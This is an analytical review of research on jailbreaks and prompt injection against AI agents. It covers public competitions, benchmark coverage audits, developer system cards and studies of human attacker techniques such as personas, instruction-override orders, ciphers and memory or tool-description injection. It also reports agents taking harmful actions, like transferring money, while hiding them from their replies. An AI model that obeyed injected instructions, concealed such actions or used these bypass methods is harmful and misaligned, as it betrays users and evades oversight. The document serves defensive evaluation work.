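*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. Participants could attack through the chat or hide instructions in outside data.

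More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% versus 4.2%), but indirect attacks also succeeded more often at extracting private data and eliciting prohibited content. An evaluation that attacked these agents only through the chat would have missed indirect injection, the more successful method.

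Dziemian and colleagues describe a second competition that tested only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

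The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures count only attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it in its reply. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed it in about a quarter of such cases, which suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the better measure of how often an agent sends money to a thief, because the money is lost even if the reply mentions the transfer.

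The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission, because participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

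Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, which are advantages that most real attackers lack. But each attack had to work within a single turn by the agent, which ruled out gradual escalation.

### How far attacks transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that beat robust models had also transferred best in the 2025 competition.

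Some attacks also worked across tasks with almost no rewording. One group of 63 near-identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. However, an attack sometimes failed when the researchers reran it on the same model it had worked on before, so transfer rates reflect run-to-run variation as well as differences between models.

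A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look almost invulnerable. This is a problem for outside researchers because the organisers, for safety reasons, published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, and chose ones that had failed to transfer to any closed model. The UK and US government institutes can access the full collection, and outside developers can ask the organisers to run the larger benchmark for them.

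Collections of past attacks also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the 2025 competition, and in the original tests most models broke nearly all of the benchmark's rules within 10 to 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that the success rate stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that a newer benchmark then replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

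Gray Swan's newer benchmark has also changed. When Anthropic released Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against the model. By September 2026, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the chance of success against the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun running these tests with its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers sometimes pass a request to an older model, but turning them on made little difference to the success rates Anthropic checked. The new attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the rise.

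### Which channels the tests cover

An injection can reach an agent through anything it reads, and researchers have studied some of these channels much more than others. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier agent benchmarks. Six included indirect injection. Four of those six tested agents that call tools, and the other two tested agents that operate a computer or browser. None tested coding agents, which read files and comments that strangers may have written.

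Newer benchmarks cover more channels. *LivePI* includes email, group chats, local files, web pages, code repositories and data returned by other services. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a results page from May 2026, lists success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *INFUSE* (October 2026) is also meant to combine different channels in one benchmark. Some everyday channels have still received little attention. Iyer and colleagues added calendar invitations to their taxonomy themselves because none of the 932 papers mentioned them as a route for injection.

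Many agents save notes about a user and read them in later sessions, so tests of stored memory need to span more than one session. An agent might ignore a hidden instruction today but save it in a note, then act on it next week. A test that ends after the first session would count this as a success for the defence. The note may also omit that the instruction came from a stranger's web page, leaving the agent with less reason to distrust it.

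Older benchmarks neglected memory as a channel for injection, but researchers are now quickly building tests for it. *Bad Memory* (2026) evaluates the injection risks that memory creates, and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies stealthy injections into the memory of personal assistants. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) focuses on the step where an agent consolidates what it has read into lasting memory. *MemHarmBench* (November 2026) tests attacks that carry over from one session to another.

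Attackers can also use tool descriptions. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide which one to use, so a tool's publisher can write one that steers the agent towards the tool or gives the agent orders. A detector that inspects only what tools return would miss this text. AgentDojo and InjecAgent put their attacks in tool results rather than descriptions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines injections by the companies that provide services to agents, and cites separate research on manipulating an agent's choice of tools.

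Agents increasingly work in teams, and a message from one agent can carry an injection to another. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injections that copy themselves across a network of agents, but their competition tested one agent at a time. The group chats in *LivePI* come closer to testing this channel, although a chat message from a stranger is easier for an agent to distrust than a report from another agent on its team. A proper test would need at least two agents, with the injection entering through one and the testers checking what the other does.

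## Which families do public benchmarks and developers test?

Researchers write about jailbreaks far more than about any other kind of attack on language models. Iyer and colleagues found named attacks in 863 of the 932 papers they examined and counted how many papers mention each kind. A paper that mentions several kinds counts in several rows.

| Kind of attack | Papers | Share of the 863 | Attack types in the taxonomy |
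|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 83% | 316 |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 22% | 47 |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 6% | 35 |
| Service disruption | 49 | 6% | 26 |
| Decoding manipulation | 44 | 5% | 6 |

Information disclosure extracts private material, such as a developer's hidden instructions or the model's training data. Decoding manipulation interferes with how the model generates its answer and often requires access to the model's internals.

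These counts measure attention rather than testing, because a paper that only names GCG as earlier work counts the same as one that runs it on ten models. The jailbreaking category is broader than its name suggests, including 48 attack types that use images, sound or video, and 36 that involve malicious code or get an agent to misuse its access.

Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of distinct attacks aimed at safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The number of distinct attacks grew for all four targets, but hijacking attacks grew faster than safety-bypass attacks.

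Iyer and colleagues also report how often a paper that mentions an attack is the one introducing it. This happens in 34.3% of mentions for service disruption and 21.9% for jailbreaking. They take the higher rate as a sign that research on disruption is expanding quickly, but it could instead mean that few researchers follow up on disruption attacks. An attack can be new only once, so the rate will be high wherever later papers rarely mention the attack again. For example, ten new attacks with 90 later mentions give a rate of 10%, and the same ten with only ten later mentions give 50%.

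### What six public benchmarks contain

For their audit, Iyer and colleagues read the documentation of three major benchmarks and matched each attack to a cell of the target-and-technique grid. They then checked whether three more benchmarks would add anything.

| Benchmark | Make-up | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful requests, 18 attack methods | 4 |
| InjecAgent | 510 cases of harmful actions, 544 of data theft | 2 |
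| AgentDojo | 629 cases in four environments, five ways of phrasing the injection | 2 |
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests, attacked with GCG | 1 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, attacked with GCG, PAIR and hand-written prompts | 2 |
| StrongREJECT | 17 attack methods, including GCG, translation into rare languages and personas | 2 |

HarmBench covers four cells, all in the safety-bypass row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover two others, indirect injection for hijacking and indirect injection for stealing information. Together, these three main benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells because they test only obfuscation and persuasion aimed at safety bypass, which HarmBench already covers.

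GCG appears in four of the six benchmarks. This probably helps explain why so many papers mention it, since anyone who reports results on these benchmarks is likely to discuss GCG. The literature counts and the benchmark audit are therefore not fully independent evidence of what researchers favour.

HarmBench has the widest range of techniques, but it doesn't spread its methods evenly:

| Technique | Methods | What they are | Coverage according to the audit |
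|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 10 | GCG and other searches that produce adversarial strings | Full |
| Persuasion | 5 | PAIR, TAP, persuasive rewriting and human-written jailbreaks | Full |
| Instructional | 3 | The plain request, and prompts written with or without examples | Partial |
| Cross-modal | 2 | Altered image patches and text shown as an image | Partial |

The methods add up to 20, although the same paper gives HarmBench's total as 18. All ten obfuscation methods are search procedures, and none uses a cipher or translation. A model could do very well on HarmBench's obfuscation attacks and still answer harmful requests encoded in Base64.

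The standard for "full" coverage is also low. Iyer and colleagues count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods in it or a test suite devoted to it. They rate AdvBench and JailbreakBench as fully covering obfuscation based on GCG alone, but rate JailbreakBench as only partially covering persuasion based on PAIR and a set of hand-written prompts. These ratings don't change the total because HarmBench covers both cells.

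Researchers can also use a benchmark to test attacks that didn't come with it. AdvBench is mainly a list of harmful requests, and people can apply any attack to them. Some have used it to test attacks on a model's internal activity, which belong to a column that the audit marks as untested. The audit describes the attacks that came with each benchmark, which matter most to a developer who runs the standard version and reports the score.

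### Why coverage can be 25% or 81%

The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, while the 81% figure weights each cell by its leaves. The four safety-bypass cells that HarmBench covers hold 78, 108, 125 and 53 leaves. The hijacking cell that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover holds 45, and their information-theft cell holds none:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) ÷ 507 = 409 ÷ 507 ≈ 81%

The result also depends on whether partial coverage counts and which of the attacker's targets matter to the reader.

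| What the reader wants covered | Cells covered | Leaves in those cells |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 6 of 24 (25%) | 409 of 507 (81%) |
| The whole grid, excluding partial coverage | 4 of 24 (17%) | 278 of 507 (55%) |
| Safety bypass only | 4 of 6 (67%) | 364 of 377 (97%) |
| Hijacking, information theft and disruption | 2 of 18 (11%) | 45 of 130 (35%) |

The cell figure measures how many combinations of target and technique have at least one public test. It suits a company that could face any of these attacks and doesn't want to assume that the well-studied ones are the most dangerous. The leaf figure measures how much of the catalogued variety of attacks falls in areas that benchmarks have tested at least in part.

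Neither figure is the share of known attack types that the benchmarks test, so 81% does not mean that four fifths of known attacks have a public test. Even if each of HarmBench's methods had its own leaf, they would cover at most 20 of the 364 leaves in its four cells, or about 5%. The leaf-weighted figure counts all 364 as tested.

The six benchmarks cover many families of jailbreak, but each only lightly. They cover fewer families for the attacker's other targets, and none tests service disruption, partly because of how they score answers. A judge that checks for harmful text can't detect an attack that makes the model spend fifty times as long on a correct, harmless answer. Adding more prompts wouldn't fix this, because the benchmark would also have to record time and cost.

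### How far to trust the audit

All four people who wrote the audit work for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that stands to gain if customers think existing tests leave them exposed. This is a reason to check the work, and Iyer and colleagues made checking easier by releasing the taxonomy and the benchmark mappings. The mapping of benchmarks to cells seems reasonable, but several of the broader claims based on it are less well supported.

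The database behind the 932 papers has no published criteria for including a paper, and it held only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey. Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias towards well-studied topics would strengthen their finding, because neglected topics would then be even more neglected than the counts suggest.

If a database collects a larger share of the papers on popular topics, neglected topics will look more neglected than they are. Suppose researchers have published 900 papers on jailbreaks and 100 on service disruption, and a database collects half of the jailbreak papers but only a fifth of the disruption papers. It will hold 450 jailbreak papers and 20 disruption papers, so disruption will make up about 4% of the database but 10% of the literature.

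The database may well undercount papers on prompt injection (192) relative to those on jailbreaking (712). The 18 missing papers came from an independent survey of AI agents, which suggests that the database is especially weak on attacks against agents. Nobody ran the same check with a survey of jailbreaks, which might have shown a similar gap.

This problem affects the literature counts and the leaf-weighted figure, but it has little effect on the count of six cells, which comes from the benchmarks' own documentation.

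The audit's empty cells are less reliable, and are only weak evidence that nobody has published an attack of that kind. The grid has no leaves for stealing information through indirect injection, and Iyer and colleagues describe such attacks as absent from the literature. Yet their own audit lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering this cell, and InjecAgent alone contains 544 data-theft cases. This is probably because each leaf can occupy only one cell, so attacks that arrive through outside data ended up under hijacking even when they can also steal information. Similarly, Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their papers include attacks that disrupt service through images or video, but that they placed these in neighbouring cells.

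It is also unclear how well six benchmarks represent the field. Adding more public benchmarks could only reduce the number of untested cells, so the result is an upper bound on the gap in public evaluation, not a lower bound as Iyer and colleagues call it. Under their mapping, at most 18 cells are untested, and public tests cover at least 25% of cells.

At least two of the untested cells may already have tests. The 2025 public competition held by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute included indirect injections meant to draw out prohibited content. Iyer and colleagues list this combination as having no benchmark. They also cite BenchOverflow (2026), which measures excessively long output from plain prompts, as evidence that service disruption is possible, but they don't consider whether it counts as a benchmark for service disruption. If both count, coverage rises to eight cells, or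 a third of the grid.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover hijacking and information theft, the two growing categories that Iyer and colleagues say no benchmark covers, so the claim that the gap may be widening has a similar weakness. The newer benchmarks for injection through email, code repositories and stored memory mostly add tests for the same two targets.

Other new benchmarks mainly add new combinations rather than new attack families. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label every test in *JailBound* with a risk category, an application domain such as science or law enforcement, and an attack type. They trained a language model on about 100,000 examples, built from existing jailbreak datasets, to write an attack for any combination of the three. They then used an open model's internals to search for stronger versions and for prompts where a small change flips the model between refusing and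 answering. The full evaluation covers 46 models.

A generator that writes prompts for a chosen attack type, risk and domain makes it much easier to fill gaps in a test set, since nobody has to write each prompt by hand. But the number of combinations can overstate the variety of attacks. Ten attack types, ten risks and ten domains make 1,000 combinations but still only ten attack types. The generator also learned from existing jailbreak collections, so it is probably poor at producing attacks from families that those collections lack. And a prompt generated as a persuasion attack may not actually work by persuasion.

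With these corrections, the audit still supports the narrower conclusion that the best-known public benchmarks test jailbreaks and indirect injection, mostly with attacks that were already prominent. These benchmarks include little or no testing of disruption or of attacks on a model's internals.

### What MLCommons leaves out

MLCommons states its own limits, so nobody has to reconstruct them from documentation. Maple and colleagues list what version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark does not test:

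- attacks that develop over several turns
- images and other media
- agents and models that use tools
- attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions
- attacks on training, including poisoned data and altered model weights
- attacks that need access to the model's internal states

The benchmark also omits closed commercial models. Maple and colleagues describe these omissions as limits of this release and plan to broaden the tests later.

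The audit's grid has no column for multi-turn attacks, and the taxonomy treats them as a form of manipulation, alongside role-play and persuasion. HarmBench is therefore marked as fully covering persuasion, although none of its five persuasion methods involves a conversation with the target. PAIR, for example, uses the target's refusals to improve a single prompt. Readers can easily see from the MLCommons list, but not from the grid, that multi-turn attacks are missing.

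A list of exclusions is also incomplete, because it contains only what its writers thought to mention. For example, the MLCommons list omits service disruption, which the benchmark can't detect. A buyer needs both the list and a grid that someone else drew up for a different purpose.

Maple and colleagues keep the twelve attacks private so that developers can't train against them and attackers can't copy them. This should keep the test fair for longer than a public benchmark, but it makes outside checks harder. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. HarmBench's attacks are public, so anyone can see that its obfuscation attacks include no ciphers, but developers can also prepare for every attack on the list.

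### What developers say they test

Developers also run their own tests, which cover some of what HarmBench and MLCommons leave out. The main sources here are Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

| Developer | Tests described | Effort described | What the results leave open |
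|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmful requests in one message and over conversations; harmful tasks for agents; injection into coding, computer and browser agents | For coding injection, 15 attempts on a fixed benchmark and an adaptive search in 40 scenarios | How attack families compare, since the card's sections follow hazards and products |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, including over longer sessions and on cyber requests | Internal and external testers, plus automated search | Which families account for the remaining failures on cyber requests |
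| Google DeepMind | Automated safety evaluations, with red teaming as a separate activity | Staff and outside raters for the Gemini app | The absolute failure rate, since the card gives changes from an earlier model |
| xAI | Single-turn jailbreak templates; injection with AgentDojo | Fixed test sets, plus outside red-teamers | How the model handles attacks that adapt |

Anthropic's card has separate sections on child safety, self-harm and election integrity, and on prompt injection against coding, computer-use and browser agents. It has no sections on role-play, encoding, persuasion or service disruption. A business can use the card to learn how the model behaves on a particular subject or in a particular product, but it would need a breakdown by attack family to learn which ways of disguising a request still work.

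The card also covers two versions of one model, Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, and Fable 5.1, which has extra protection against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations. On Anthropic's chat website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved both results.

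Anthropic reports internal and external attacks on Fable 5.1's protection against cyber misuse, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since replaced this model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) again describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version.

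In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyber requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of responses that weren't refusals therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. A single average can't show whether the remaining failures are spread across many attack families or come from one that nearly always works, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

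OpenAI also used automated red teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many requests, and used the results to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. It calls this search intensive and the testing of Astra rigorous. Readers can't compare OpenAI's effort with another developer's from these descriptions, but they could from the number of attempts, their cost and the attackers' access to the model.

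According to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's evaluations page, OpenAI used StrongREJECT along with jailbreaks collected from human red-teamers, and scored the model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. With StrongREJECT's 17 techniques, that would be the strongest one or two. A model that resisted 15 of the 17 on every request and always failed against the other two would score 88% on average safety but 0% on this measure. The stricter score is a better summary because it is closer to what an attacker with several techniques would experience, but it still can't account for attack families missing from the set.

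OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The note is about the model's own misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to attacks that nobody tried.

Google's published results are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind states that the safety scores on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card come from automated evaluations, with no human evaluation or red teaming. It gives each score as a change in percentage points, so an improvement from 40% to 42% looks the same as one from 90% to 92%. Existing customers can use the scores to see whether an upgrade made the model more or less safe, but new customers can't use them to judge how safe it is.

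Google red-teams its models and products, including agents and systems that draw on users' personal information (Google, 2026). The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, cites Google's statement that its own teams and external raters red-team the Gemini app, and notes that Google did not name the outside parties. Neither source specifies which attack families this testing covers. Google's practice may have changed since February, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page includes an October 2026 update for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

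xAI gives the plainest description of its methods. xAI applies single-turn jailbreak templates to harmful requests and measures whether they make the model answer something it had previously refused. This isolates the effect of the attack, much as the resilience gap does, except that it doesn't count requests where the attack makes the model safer. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack.

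That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can train a model to recognise fixed templates. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model for red teaming focused on catastrophic risks. They could have found weaknesses that the fixed tests miss, depending on how much freedom and time they had.

### What government institutes have tested

Government institutes attack some of the same models, and their results become public in different ways. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, lists a subsection on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. That subsection is in the alignment chapter, which deals mainly with the model's own behaviour, so the testing shouldn't count as a test of jailbreak resistance without further evidence.

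Government institutes have also contributed to the set of 28 jailbreaks that Anthropic used in its research. The set mixes their findings with bug reports, so it can't show which families the institutes tried or how often their attempts failed. The 2025 competition is more informative about coverage because its organisers reported the total number of attempts and separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks.

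## Which techniques do human attackers use?

*Guarding the Guardrails* gives a detailed count of what people try when they attack a model by hand. In its red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks, such as drawing out biased or dangerous text, making the model invent facts and getting it to reveal a secret word. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

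### What the students tried

The researchers labelled the conversations by hand and grouped the techniques into seven families. They also used separate labels for plain requests and ready-made triggers.

| Label | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a character, or the request a fictional or innocent setting | 696 | 15.1% |
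| Goal conflict | Sets the model's instructions against each other, for example by forbidding refusals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distracting or complicated material | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, pleads or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up misleading or escalating material in the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the form of the request | 139 | 9.4% |
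| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or a special mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 6.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Pastes in a trigger that an earlier automated search found | 51 | 23.5% |

Here, "data poisoning" means that the attacker plants false claims or examples of harmful answers in the conversation, or starts innocently and escalates. The term usually refers to corrupting the data that a model learns from, but these attacks don't change the model itself. Escalation alone succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations in which students used it.

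Most conversations carry several labels, so the seven families total 2,296 labels, and the 185 successful conversations are counted 311 times across them. A family's success rate is therefore the rate for conversations that contained it, some of which may have succeeded for another reason. Conversations with impersonation or fiction, about half of the total, succeeded only slightly more often than the rest (15.1% against 12.0%).

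The task also affects success rates. Students succeeded 48% of the time when the task was to break an arbitrary rule in the model's instructions, so an attack family could look strong only because people often used it on that task.

The 23.5% for automatic attacks comes from 12 successes in 51 conversations, so few that the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. The students had no time to search for triggers themselves, but they could paste in ones that researchers had already published. Iyer and colleagues would classify such strings as obfuscation. If no conversation has both labels, merging automatic attacks with encoding gives 25 successes in 190 conversations, or 13.2%, which would move encoding from last place among the seven families to fourth.

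These rates should not be applied to frontier models. Minerva-7B probably can't read many ciphers, so the low rate for encoding may reflect the model's limited ability rather than good safety training. The model also lacked the classifiers that protect some commercial products, and the students had only two hours, which is too little time to develop an elaborate attack. The results are better evidence of what educated beginners try first than of how well each technique works on frontier models.

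### Prompts that people share

People who post jailbreak prompts online are a larger and less supervised group. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. They sorted the prompts by similar wording into 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. The earliest large group used the "Do Anything Now" persona, or DAN, a character who supposedly has no rules. Later prompts added orders to ignore earlier instructions, a fake developer mode and demands that the model always answer.

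This kind of collection favours text that anyone can copy and paste. An attack that escalates over a conversation is harder to share, because each message depends on the model's last reply. Wording is also a poor guide to technique, since two groups of prompts with little text in common can both rely on role-play.

Most people who shared these prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% posted only one jailbreak prompt, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Public collections can therefore lack prompts that even amateurs have been using for months.

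These prompts also lose their value as tests once developers respond. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

People also tend to post what they find entertaining. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 prompts built from conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot had posted on a forum. Many of these users were testing the chatbot's limits, trying to train it like a pet or starting sexual conversations. These are real attempts to get around safeguards, but they have little in common with a request for help with a weapon.

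### What chat logs can and can't reveal

Chat logs also capture attempts that people might not bother to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on two public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small, lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then identified about 105,000 uses of a tactic in the almost 17,000 remaining prompts, roughly six per prompt, and the researchers grouped these into 5,688 clusters. Role-play, coded language and fictional characters were among the most common themes.

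These clusters are much narrower than attack families. The starting list of 35 tactics includes asking politely and adding instructions about style, which people often do without thinking about safeguards. "Coded language" mostly means replacing harmful words with pseudonyms or indirect references.

The selection method also makes ciphers less likely to appear in the collection, because a moderation filter may not flag a request it can't read, and a small model can't give a harmful answer to a request it can't decode. The collection includes only single messages, so it excludes gradual escalation. It is therefore weak evidence that ciphers or long conversations are rare, though it is good evidence that role-play and fiction are common among ordinary users.

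A larger study of chat logs suggests that jailbreaks use ordinary language. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations and compared about 104,000 of them on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, even in data from communities where people try to break chatbots.

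That result depends heavily on the definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted an attempt whenever software rated the user's text as toxic, and a success whenever it also rated the reply as toxic. An insult could therefore count as an attempt, while a polite or encoded request for weapon instructions might not. This makes their large study better evidence about toxic conversations than about deliberate attacks. Shen and colleagues, who relied largely on users' own tags to identify jailbreak prompts, found that these were on average 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts.

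Labelling the logs with a language model would not fully solve this problem. In a follow-up experiment on 91 successful attacks from the Sapienza challenge, GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when the researchers gave it their taxonomy. It did much worse at identifying the techniques likely to make the target model comply. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the families that human annotators had marked. An automated count across millions of chats could therefore miss most of the techniques used.

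With surveys, researchers don't have to detect jailbreak attempts in text, but they depend on people's memory and honesty. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. This broad definition could include just rewording a refused question. The survey asked about motives rather than techniques, so it can't show which attack families these people used, but it suggests that people who jailbreak chatbots are a large and mostly ordinary group.

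### How contests shape the attacks

Contests give people a reason to keep trying, but their rules affect which techniques are worth using. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for $37,500 in prizes. Contestants had to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, despite its instructions to do something else. This is prompt injection with a harmless goal, so contestants mostly had to override instructions rather than get a model to help with something dangerous.

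The scoring rewarded short prompts, but it rewarded beating ChatGPT far more:

Score = difficulty × (100,000 − prompt length in tokens), doubled for ChatGPT

At difficulty 1, a 500-token prompt that beat one of the other models scored 99,500, while a 5,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT scored 190,000. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which didn't count as a success. One team got around this by padding a prompt with thousands of tokens, leaving ChatGPT only enough room to print the phrase. The technique suited the contest, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted detailed weapon instructions.

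The contest's count of techniques is rough, because GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the prompts and its labels matched the researchers' labels about 75% of the time. Nearly all the prompts combined two or more instructions. The second most common technique was orders to ignore earlier instructions according to the paper's text, but prompts that continue the existing context according to a chart caption.

A more recent game, Gandalf, shows how attackers adapt to the defence they face. Players try to get a password out of a language model, and when a filter looks for the password in the model's answer, a player can ask for it backwards. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an experiment in October and November 2024 in which 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts and the researchers randomly varied the model, the type of application and the order of some defences. The researchers later replayed the last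 prompt from each session against three different defences. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by all three, so a technique that fails against one defence may well work against another.

Some platforms also let people automate their attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site with security challenges for language models. The site accepted attacks by program and supplied example code, but users automated any part of their work in only about 5% of cases, where a case is one user's work on one challenge. They solved the challenge in 69.5% of those cases, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

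Automation may not explain the whole difference. People who can program an attack are probably more skilled, and the researchers, who work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, classified every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which also selects for persistence. The totals can also mislead. One user made 37,698 of the attempts, or about 18%, so a count by attempt would give that person's habits more weight than those of hundreds of casual users.

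### What paid experts send in

The 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, come mostly from much more experienced people. The study's catalogue credits them to these sources:

| Source | Ciphers | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty programme | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Red teams at the UK and US government institutes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
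| Published research | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A public jailbreaker known as Pliny | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 28 |

Fourteen of the 20 attacks from the bounty programme and the red teams use ciphers. Some turn letters into chess openings, animal names or keyboard positions. Ciphers make sense against a product whose classifiers read both the question and the answer, because a cipher can hide either or both. Eleven of the 14 attacks also use a persona, injected instructions or a disguised form of answer.

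Ciphers also work better on stronger models. The researchers applied the 28 attacks to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference came from complex ciphers that Haiku couldn't decode. An attack could therefore be useful to a bounty hunter even if it would have been useless to the students in Rome.

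But the 28 attacks can't show how often experts use ciphers, because the researchers chose them to cover a broad range of techniques and didn't list everything that attackers sent. Five of the seven attacks they took from published research are also ciphers, about the same share as among the experts' attacks, so the researchers' choices may explain part of the pattern. Each attack also had to work as a template that a program could apply to any question, which excludes conversations that adapt to the model's replies. Many of the attacks targeted safeguards against biological weapons, and people attacking other safeguards might work differently.

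Ciphers are also not necessarily the strongest attacks today. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, the best attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text to place before the question. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time. The best cipher did so 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

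### Attackers who publish nothing

None of these sources samples criminals directly, and criminals have good reason to keep a working method private. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that underground services built on public models use jailbreak prompts, but a service's customers may never see the prompt. The logs and contests could include a few criminals, but there is no way to identify them.

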